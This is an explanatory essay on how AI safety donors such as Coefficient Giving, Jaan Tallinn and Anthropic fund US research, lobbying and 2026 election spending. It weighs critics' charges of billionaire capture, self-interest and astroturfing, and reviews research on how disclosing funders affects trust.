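# Political spending by AI safety donors: backlash and the cost to legitimacy

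## Who are the AI safety donors, and how do they spend on politics?

AI safety donors are people, foundations and companies that fund work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Much of their money goes to researchers. Some goes into American politics, including policy staff, lobbying and tens of millions of dollars of campaign spending in the 2026 congressional elections. Opponents have responded by attacking the money as well as the policies it supports. How much those attacks hurt the cause matters to anyone deciding whether to give.

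Many of the donors belong to or are close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Its members began to worry about advanced AI well before most politicians did.

### The donors and their opponents

The largest AI safety donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Through their foundation, Good Ventures, they have given away more than $5 billion across all causes, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff of its own. The couple work with Open Philanthropy, a funder and adviser they co-founded, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) stressed that it wanted to work with more donors. It handled more than $200 million from other donors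 in 2025, across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. These figures come from Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Most of the grants it gives as examples went to research organisations, and the largest of them was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group.

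Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, gives on a smaller scale. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in grants for that year. His 2025 round came to $34.33 million, including nearly $10 million in matching pledges that pay out only if other donors also give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs these rounds for Tallinn. Most of the grantees in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* do research, but some do policy advocacy, such as the AI Policy Institute (about $1.6 million), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000) and Encode ($516,000). For 2026 the fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

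Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a more unusual donor because it builds the technology it wants governments to regulate. On 12 February 2026 it announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million, which brought the total to $40 million.

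Anthropic barred the use of the February money to influence federal elections, so it could not pay for campaign advertisements, although many news reports assumed it would. Neither Anthropic nor the recipient disclosed the restriction until a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer, an AI policy publication whose own main donor is Coefficient Giving, published the story as *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. In July Anthropic described the restriction more broadly, saying that neither gift may go towards influencing any federal, state or local race.

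Anthropic's employees, on the other hand, do spend their own money on elections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First's election committees, and five colleagues gave about $2.15 million between them. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in a database of political money, groups these gifts under the company's name and describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. Readers can easily mistake staff gifts for corporate ones in a list sorted this way, because donors have to state their employer in federal filings.

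Many of the smaller donors come from EA circles. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave Public First's committees $500,000. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's EA community, has given to candidates of both parties. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported that Eliosoff started giving after watching the early fundraising of Leading the Future, the main opposing network.

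Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million on politicians friendly to the AI industry, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). It wants one light set of federal rules and opposes stricter state laws. By the end of that year, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given it $12.5 million, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026).

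Public First started a few months later as a counterweight. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. It consists of a non-profit called Public First Action and three election committees, one that supports Democrats, one that supports Republicans and one that supports both.

### From research grants to super PACs

Visible spending is political or advocacy spending that the public, the press or an opponent can trace to its donor, either immediately or after someone exposes it. Some channels open to safety donors make spending much easier to trace than others.

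Research grants get the least attention. US private foundations must list their grants in public annual tax returns, but the returns come out long after the grants are paid. People who give directly to a research charity don't have to disclose their donations publicly, and the charity generally doesn't have to either. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish lists of grants voluntarily.

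A policy fellowship pays a specialist's salary for a fixed period of work in a legislator's office, a government agency or a think tank. When a donor funds a charity that selects and places the fellows, the grant follows the same rules as any other charitable grant and does not appear in election filings.

Advocacy groups openly try to change laws or opinions. Those with ordinary charitable status may lobby only within limits and may not take sides in elections. A group that wants more freedom can organise under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, as Public First Action did. Such a group may lobby without limit for its mission and do some election work, and it generally need not name its donors publicly. It does not have to disclose how much it has raised until it files an annual return, as Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explained about a different group. Political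 spending whose original donors stay undisclosed is called dark money.

Election work cannot be Public First Action's primary activity, which practitioners usually take to mean that it must be less than half of the group's spending. Anthropic's restricted gifts can therefore help with elections indirectly. Under that reading, each dollar the group spends on public education allows almost a dollar of election spending from another donor's gift.

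Lobbying, which means paying people to put a case to legislators and officials, is better documented because federal law requires quarterly reports of the amounts and subjects. Anthropic reported spending nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and it spent more in the first half of that year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). When a non-profit lobbies, the reports name the non-profit but usually not its funders.

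Advertising can count as either education or electioneering. Public First Action ran a campaign that praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asked people to call and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. An advertisement like this, which does not tell anyone how to vote, does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules. But a 501(c)(4) that buys an advertisement for or against a federal candidate has to report the purchase to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

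Donors can also give directly to candidates, up to $3,500 each for the primary and general election. The FEC publishes the name and employer of anyone whose gifts reach $200. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations, worth more than $880,000, according to an analysis of the filings in Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors among them worked on safety. These gifts are all on the public record, but they drew little press coverage.

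The most conspicuous channel is the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and that must report its donors. Its advertisements often leave out the donors' main concern. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth described this method, which Leading the Future borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry. The super PAC praises a friendly candidate or attacks a hostile one over healthcare or inflation, to show other politicians what happens to people who oppose it. Eliosoff voiced concern about this effect, that candidates would avoid talking about AI for fear of a rich opponent.

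The reporting rules for super PACs have two gaps, the first of which is timing. According to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a group must report election spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days of a race it must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Groups report their donors on a slower schedule, so the names can come out after the vote. In Colorado, Public First Action sent $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC for electing Latino candidates, which then spent $1 million promoting Manny Rutinel and $1 million attacking his primary opponent. Voters saw only the Latino group's name until Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the source the day after Rutinel won.

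The other gap in disclosure arises when money passes through a non-profit. When Public First Action gives to its own super PACs, the filings list Public First Action but not its donors. By April 2026 it had given at least $5.5 million this way. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reasoned that, since Anthropic's money could not be used, all of it must have come from donors the public could not identify. At that point, Leading the Future, which also has a non-profit arm, had named all the donors to its main super PACs. Safety donors disagree about whether this anonymity is wise.

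### The sums in 2026

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, $20 million of it in the preceding ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. That total includes Anthropic's February gift but not its July one, which must have brought the total to at least $100 million. Much of the money raised is unavailable for elections.

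In October, Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races, including gifts from individual researchers. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) used FEC data up to 6 November and found that super PACs favoring regulation had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by those on the industry side. Gage's figure is later but smaller than Curi's, probably because it covers only super PAC spending.

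| Sum | What it measures | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Over $1 billion, expected in 2026 | Grants that Coefficient Giving commits to technical AI safety, security and field-building | A different kind of spending from the election totals |
| Over $80 million, by end of June | Everything Public First Action had raised | Contains Anthropic's first $20 million; part of it reappears below as election spending |
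| $40 million, February and July | Gifts from Anthropic to Public First Action | Half of it is in the $80 million |
| $23.3 million, 2026 elections | Spending by Public First's three super PACs, from Citation Needed | Falls largely or wholly within both totals below |
| $48 million, reported 14 October | Spending on races by safety groups and individuals, from Curi | Covers much of the same spending as the next row |
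| $44.4 million, to 6 November | Super PAC spending on the side of regulation, from Gage | Covers much of the same spending as the row above |

Adding these figures up would count some dollars two or three times. A gift to Public First Action in March could appear as money raised, then as a super PAC's spending, then again in both of the broad totals. Curi published no full breakdown, so outsiders can't work out the exact overlap. A count of AI super PACs can also miss money that moves through a group with no obvious link to AI, as in Colorado.

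The broad totals also include money from people who are not AI safety donors in the strict sense. Both count Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million by October. Gage describes it as a populist group that gets money from tech workers and teachers' unions and is more concerned with who controls AI than with catastrophe. By any of these counts, election spending is still small compared with research funding. The full $48 million is less than 5% of what Coefficient alone expected to commit in 2026.

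Fundraising claims about the other side need similar care. Leading the Future said it had raised more than $125 million in 2025, while its committees reported a little over $50 million to the FEC, and by April 2026 its claim had grown to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Unpaid pledges may explain part of the gap, and pledges can fall through. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

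### What counts as a cost of spending

Backlash is a hostile reaction to political spending, or to the people behind it, that harms the spenders' cause. The industry network Leading the Future may have provoked some. Public First's organisers said they raised $20 million in ten days because of anger at the network's attacks on candidates who favour regulation. That explanation suited them, but it is plausible, and Public First's own spending could just as easily provoke the same reaction.

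Most of the harm would come from lost legitimacy. The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy in 1995 as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of the society around it. This is perceived legitimacy. Normative legitimacy is whether an actor's influence is in fact justified, regardless of perception. A donor who secretly buys a law keeps a good reputation until someone finds out, while a false rumour can ruin the reputation of one who pays for honest research. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, but judging normative legitimacy requires an argument about who ought to have power in a democracy.

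A legitimacy cost is the influence, trust or allies that a cause loses because its funding looks improper. Since the loss depends on appearances, a false accusation can cause it as easily as a true one. One of the more damaging accusations is astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign that a few people organised or paid for as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. A campaign with rich backers is not astroturfing unless it pretends to be spontaneous.

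Hostility to AI safety as a cause is different from backlash against its donors' political spending. When Leading the Future launched, its leaders complained of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down. They and their donors oppose strict regulation, and would presumably have opposed it even if every safety group relied on small donations. By contrast, donors' money made possible an attack on Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety law and ran for Congress in 2026. After Public First supported him, his opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires.

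The damage caused by large donations is the difference between how much an attack hurt the campaign and how much it would have hurt, if it had come at all, had small donations funded the same campaign. The donations usually account for only part of the damage, because people who already disliked AI regulation would have attacked anyway. They have good reason to talk about the donors, especially when polls show that most voters want more regulation.

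## What have critics accused these donors of, and how much of it is true?

Critics make three main charges against AI safety donors: that a few billionaires have captured AI policy, that the donors stand to profit from the rules they promote, and that much of the visible support for those rules is fake. The critics are usually right about who paid whom, and roughly how much. Their claims about what the payments achieved are weaker, and several critics have their own financial or political interests at stake.

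### Billionaire capture

Critics have accused these donors of billionaire capture, meaning that a few very rich people have taken control of a public decision. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, is still the most detailed case for this charge. It is about the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the people it paid for in Washington.

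Many of them were fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, which a 1970 law on staff exchanges allows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to have a licence to build advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

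Politico also traced large grants to research institutes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, almost all of its funding. RAND, a much older think tank, had received more than $15 million that year for its chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend on AI and biosecurity at his discretion. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and had just joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

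Two specialists in government ethics objected to the fellowships. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a seemingly independent foundation.

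Other critics cared more about what the fellows worked on. The computer scientists Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would give its limited attention to human extinction and neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. This is a disagreement about which risks matter most, so tracing grants can't settle it.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress, fund congressional fellows too. Spokespeople for several of the offices said that elected members or senior staff were in charge.

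These replies hold up fairly well, but they have gaps. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Later tax filings don't show this either. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from those filings, lists gifts of $7.5 million and $3.4 million in 2024 from organisations that run donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which someone recommends gifts to charities. The filings name the organisation that runs the account, so the original donor is unknown.

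Politico's grant figures were accurate or too low. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows, which Politico had rounded to nearly $3 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* confirms a $5.5 million gift to RAND. Politico put RAND's biosecurity gift at $10 million, but Open Philanthropy's grants database later listed it at $14 million. RAND received another $10.5 million in the month the story came out, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). The three gifts to RAND total $30 million, about twice what Politico had reported.

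Open Philanthropy published its grants, and Horizon listed its fellows on its own website, which was one of Politico's sources. The common embellishment that Open Philanthropy wielded influence "covertly", which Lazzaro (2023) repeated in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* days after Politico's story appeared, was therefore wrong. In the most secretive episode that Politico found, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent a licensing proposal to members of another billionaire's philanthropic network, claiming to have shown it to about 40 congressional staff. Alstott asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND said was because the draft was unfinished.

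In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had also given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI. They had worked mainly on the section requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. It later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though its researchers had offered expertise.

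So RAND did help write the kind of rules Open Philanthropy favoured, in the same year that it took about $30 million from Open Philanthropy. It is harder to say whether the money changed RAND's advice. RAND says its guidelines stop funders from influencing its conclusions. Matheny and Alstott were both well known in effective altruist circles, so they may well have given the same advice without the grants, though probably with fewer colleagues to help them write it.

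Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went much further in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. This is false, because Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of its money and neither company controls it. Cruz also described the order as a plan to control speech, which is a strange reading of a requirement to report safety tests. He sent the letter less than two months before a presidential election and used much of it to attack the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris.

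The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported another White House connection. While serving under Biden, Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, and Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the limits in a 2025 letter. The suggestion of a favour to Anthropic is weak, because the company wrote that letter years after Buchanan had joined the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Moskovitz was not in effect funding a White House adviser. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior staff.

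The safety groups were also small by the standards of Washington lobbying. In *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, a February 2024 Politico report, Bordelon found that the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter. The companies were lobbying on many subjects besides AI, but the gap is still very large. Lobbying totals leave out fellowships and think tanks, where the safety donors had put most of their Washington money.

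Politico's evidence better supports a charge of influence than one of capture. The grants gave people who worried about catastrophic risks many more places in Washington than they would otherwise have had. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them, though critics say this still gives rich people's preferences extra weight. But the donors did not control the decisions. Congress never passed Blumenthal's licensing plan, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

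### Self-interest

Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Tallinn was also an early investor. When Politico reported on the donors' ties to Anthropic in 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, was one of the four members of Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had hired Karnofsky.

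Open Philanthropy also had ties to OpenAI. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Relations later worsened, and by 2025 OpenAI's president was funding the super PAC network that opposes the safety donors.

Both sides agree that these ties exist but disagree about what motives can be inferred from them. In 2023 Moskovitz promised that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to a charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. These steps are good evidence against the claim that he funds AI safety to get richer, but they don't remove every incentive. A charity that holds Anthropic shares can make more grants when Anthropic does well,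 and the people who depend on those grants may find it harder to criticise the company.

Moskovitz, at least, has criticised Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times profile from the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. By then Moskovitz's investment was probably worth billions. He had been a non-voting observer on the company's board and had repeatedly worried on social media that it was advancing too fast for society to control.

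Raji made a different version of the self-interest charge in Politico's report, arguing that licensing would entrench the largest companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, because only a few companies could meet its demands. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on companies with vast resources but not on start-ups. Politico noted that many AI experts disagreed with Levine.

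Who is right depends on how the rule is written. If every developer needs a licence, the paperwork takes a bigger share of a start-up's budget than of OpenAI's, and the rule protects the big firms. If the rule applies only above a high threshold, most start-ups pay nothing. The company most likely to be hurt is then a challenger just below the threshold, which must take on the extra cost just as it becomes a serious competitor.

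California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test for catastrophic risks only if they built models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth-led group Encode, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on income support and monopolies. Opponents attacked the sponsors' money and motives as well as the bill, often presenting the bill as the work of a wealthy effective altruist lobby.

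The most specific attack came from Pirate Wires, a technology publication. It pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and could have found customers among firms the bill covered. This was a real conflict of interest, and Hendrycks gave up his equity within weeks, though the bill's opponents could reasonably ask why he hadn't done so before the campaign began. The founder of Pirate Wires also worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

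Other claims about SB 1047 were false. The start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led much of the opposition. Some opponents warned that developers could go to prison if someone misused their models. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the criminal penalty covered lying to the state under oath, and later removed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He did not mention the sponsors' donors in his explanation.

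Anthropic's reluctance to support SB 1047 makes it seem less likely that the bill's sponsors were working for the company. Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken the bill's enforcement, and Dario Amodei waited until the bill was amended to write that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Altman, by contrast, had urged Congress to license AI companies, although OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

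The best-known accusation against Anthropic came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser. He wrote on X that the company was using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. He also blamed it for a rush of state AI laws that he said hurt start-ups. According to Fortune (2025), Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to sneak in national rules through California.

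Anthropic had campaigned for state regulation. It had opposed a federal ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that Newsom signed in September 2025. The stricter duties in SB 53, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cited this exemption for smaller developers in his reply to Sacks, and it largely answers the complaint about start-ups.

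The narrower suspicion that SB 53 gave Anthropic an advantage is fair. Anthropic already published the kind of plan the law requires, so complying took it little extra work, while any competitor that took less care would have to catch up. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had published plans too, so the advantage was probably small. Krishnan was right that a California law affects the whole country, because most of the leading companies are based there. But nothing about SB 53 was sneaky, because legislators debated it in public for months and Anthropic announced its support.

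Later events also make the charge of regulatory capture harder to believe. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its two most advanced models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other companies.

The accusers had interests too. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology companies. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders were by then financing Leading the Future. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in 2026 super PACs with money from Meta and technology executives repeated the charge that safety "doomers" were promoting rules to favour Anthropic. The accusers' companies and donors would save money if voters believed them, though that doesn't make the accusations wrong.

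### Astroturfing

According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks alleged large-scale astroturfing in November 2025, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

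The polling does not support this. Ipsos, the firm behind those numbers, asked the same question in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, and 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks. The gap already existed, and Americans became slightly more positive during the years of alleged propaganda. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

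Sacks took the idea of a $1 billion network from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping organisations that warn about AI. Weiss-Blatt counted more than $1 billion in funding for efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI. The money came from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The map covers hundreds of organisations, including university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups.

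The total is plausible, given that Coefficient alone committed more than $500 million in 2024 and 2025. But most of that money is for research, such as studying how to control AI systems, rather than public relations. Weiss-Blatt called the network a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one. That fairly describes its funding, but top-down funding alone does not make a movement astroturfed.

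The mention of Bankman-Fried is also out of date. FTX collapsed in 2022, and its administrators later sold its stake in Anthropic for $884 million to repay customers, according to Fortune.

Other critics cited still larger sums. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, attributed $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient and called the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute "front groups". Most of that money must have gone to Coefficient's other causes, such as global health and farm animal welfare, because its spending on AI has been far smaller. But the New York Post presented Bull Moose's overall total of $5.9 billion as money that "doomers" had spent. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's article deceptive.

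The strongest example of astroturfing, Humans First, is much smaller. It described itself as a nonpartisan social movement of everyday people, but according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in California and later set up a companion lobbying group. Its website did not name them, and its early Instagram account showed mostly staff from organisations with ties to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) confirmed that Humans First grew out of a Center for AI Safety project.

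In March 2026 the movement held a meeting in a New York church hall with activists from the left and the right. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have powerful AI models examined before release.

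The Dossier also reported, correctly, that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records one grant of $5.16 million and links to three others, for a total of about $12.5 million. But Open Philanthropy (2023) described the last of them, made that October, as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. That money should have run out well over a year before Humans First held its New York meeting, so Kremer had good grounds for telling the Examiner that Moskovitz had not funded the center for several years. However, Tallinn's fund was still supporting the center's lobbying arm in 2025, so the movement's parent had not stopped taking money from safety donors.

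The charge of astroturfing fits the early Humans First, because professional advocates set it up and presented it as a movement of ordinary people without making their own role clear. It fits the later version less well, because Kremer and Bannon are real conservatives with large followings and no obvious reason to take orders from effective altruists. The Dossier accepted that Bannon's doubts about AI might be genuine. It also claimed that Humans First exists to censor speech, but that claim has no support beyond the author's belief that "safety" is a code word.

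Safety donors also pay people to make videos and posts about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 such projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The institute advertised the programme on its website, but viewers could still mistake a video for an independent opinion if its maker doesn't mention the grant.

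In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. In several of the subpoenas, it asked who funded the organisations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind it.

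OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was funding its critics, since he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Encode and the Midas Project both said that Musk did not fund them, and OpenAI had published no evidence to the contrary when it defended the subpoenas. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that OpenAI had demanded Encode's private messages about SB 53, which have little to do with Musk's lawsuit. A company that wanted to discourage its critics would have had reason to ask for the same documents. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly expressed discomfort with the subpoenas.

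A journalist whose salary came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that places fellows in newsrooms, wrote an NBC News article on OpenAI's subpoenas. Tarbell's donors included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations OpenAI had subpoenaed. OpenAI complained about the article, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. At about the same time, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused Tarbell's funders of paying for reporters who amplified their concerns.

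The Examiner's facts about the money were sound, and Tarbell's fellowship programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. NBC had disclosed the connection in its article. Tarbell said that neither it nor its donors had any say over what fellows wrote, and the Examiner did not report any instance of a donor interfering. The Examiner's main evidence was that fellows often wrote about harms such as deepfakes, chatbots that encourage self-harm and the energy use of data centres, but reporters without fellowships write about these too. The donors probably increased the amount of critical AI journalism, since struggling newsrooms got reporters they didn't have to pay for. Readers can reasonably want to know about that influence over which subjects get covered.

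By September 2026 the Examiner had turned this into a charge against a whole group of organisations. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote that Anthropic's allies back organisations warning about AI. This is true of many safety groups in the sense that Moskovitz and Tallinn, who funded them, also invested in Anthropic. The quotation marks around "independent" also imply that the groups serve the company.

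The Center for AI Safety is a good test of whether groups funded by these donors are fronts for Anthropic, because it has taken money from both investors. It published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The center had already signed a joint statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control. A front group would hardly have published such a paper on the eve of the largest share sale in history.

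## Do people trust a message less when they learn who paid for it?

Accusations about donors harm a cause only if they make people think less of it. Political scientists have studied this for more than a decade, mostly by showing people an advertisement or a candidate and telling some of them who paid. Learning who paid usually hurts the advertisement or candidate, but the effect is often small and can disappear when people also know the candidate's party.

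Learning who paid for a message can reduce trust in several ways. People may discount the message because its funder stands to gain from it, as they might discount a tobacco company's research on smoking. They may be angry that the funding was hidden, whoever the funder was. They may also become suspicious of independent groups that share the same aims. A donor who gives openly avoids anger about concealment, but people may still discount the message, and the donor can do little about suspicion caused by another donor's secrecy.

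### Exposed front groups

DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* (2011) describes an early experiment on climate messages, in which more than 200 students read websites that researchers had written for an invented organisation, Climate Clarity. Some students saw the kind of material that industry front groups publish, and others saw the environmentalists' case. Each site named ExxonMobil or the Conservation Heritage Fund as its funder, cited donations, or gave no information about its funding. The funder's identity made no significant difference to the students' views, even when the funder was ExxonMobil.

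The students found the front-group material less trustworthy than the rest, but they still became more doubtful about the science and about whether humans cause global warming. Lower trust in a message therefore does not prove that it has less influence. However, the researchers split the students into small groups, each with a different combination of material and funder, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

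Lock and Seele found a much stronger reaction when they told people outright about a deception. They wrote short scenarios, some about genuine grassroots lobbying and others about astroturfing. People considered the astroturfing organisation barely trustworthy or authentic and associated it with manipulation. Those who thought the practice was common trusted the organisation even less, although they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

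Anger at concealment explains this pattern better than discounting does, because the climate websites openly named ExxonMobil and lost little trust. On this evidence, Humans First took a bigger risk by hiding its origins than a group takes by listing its donors.

In *Poisoning the Well*, the sociologists Edward Walker and Andrew Le found that people who learned that one advocacy group was a front had less trust in advocacy groups in general. If that holds for AI, an accurate story about one fake movement could reduce trust in safety groups that had no part in it. It could also reduce trust in groups on the industry's side, so safety groups would not necessarily lose more trust than their opponents.

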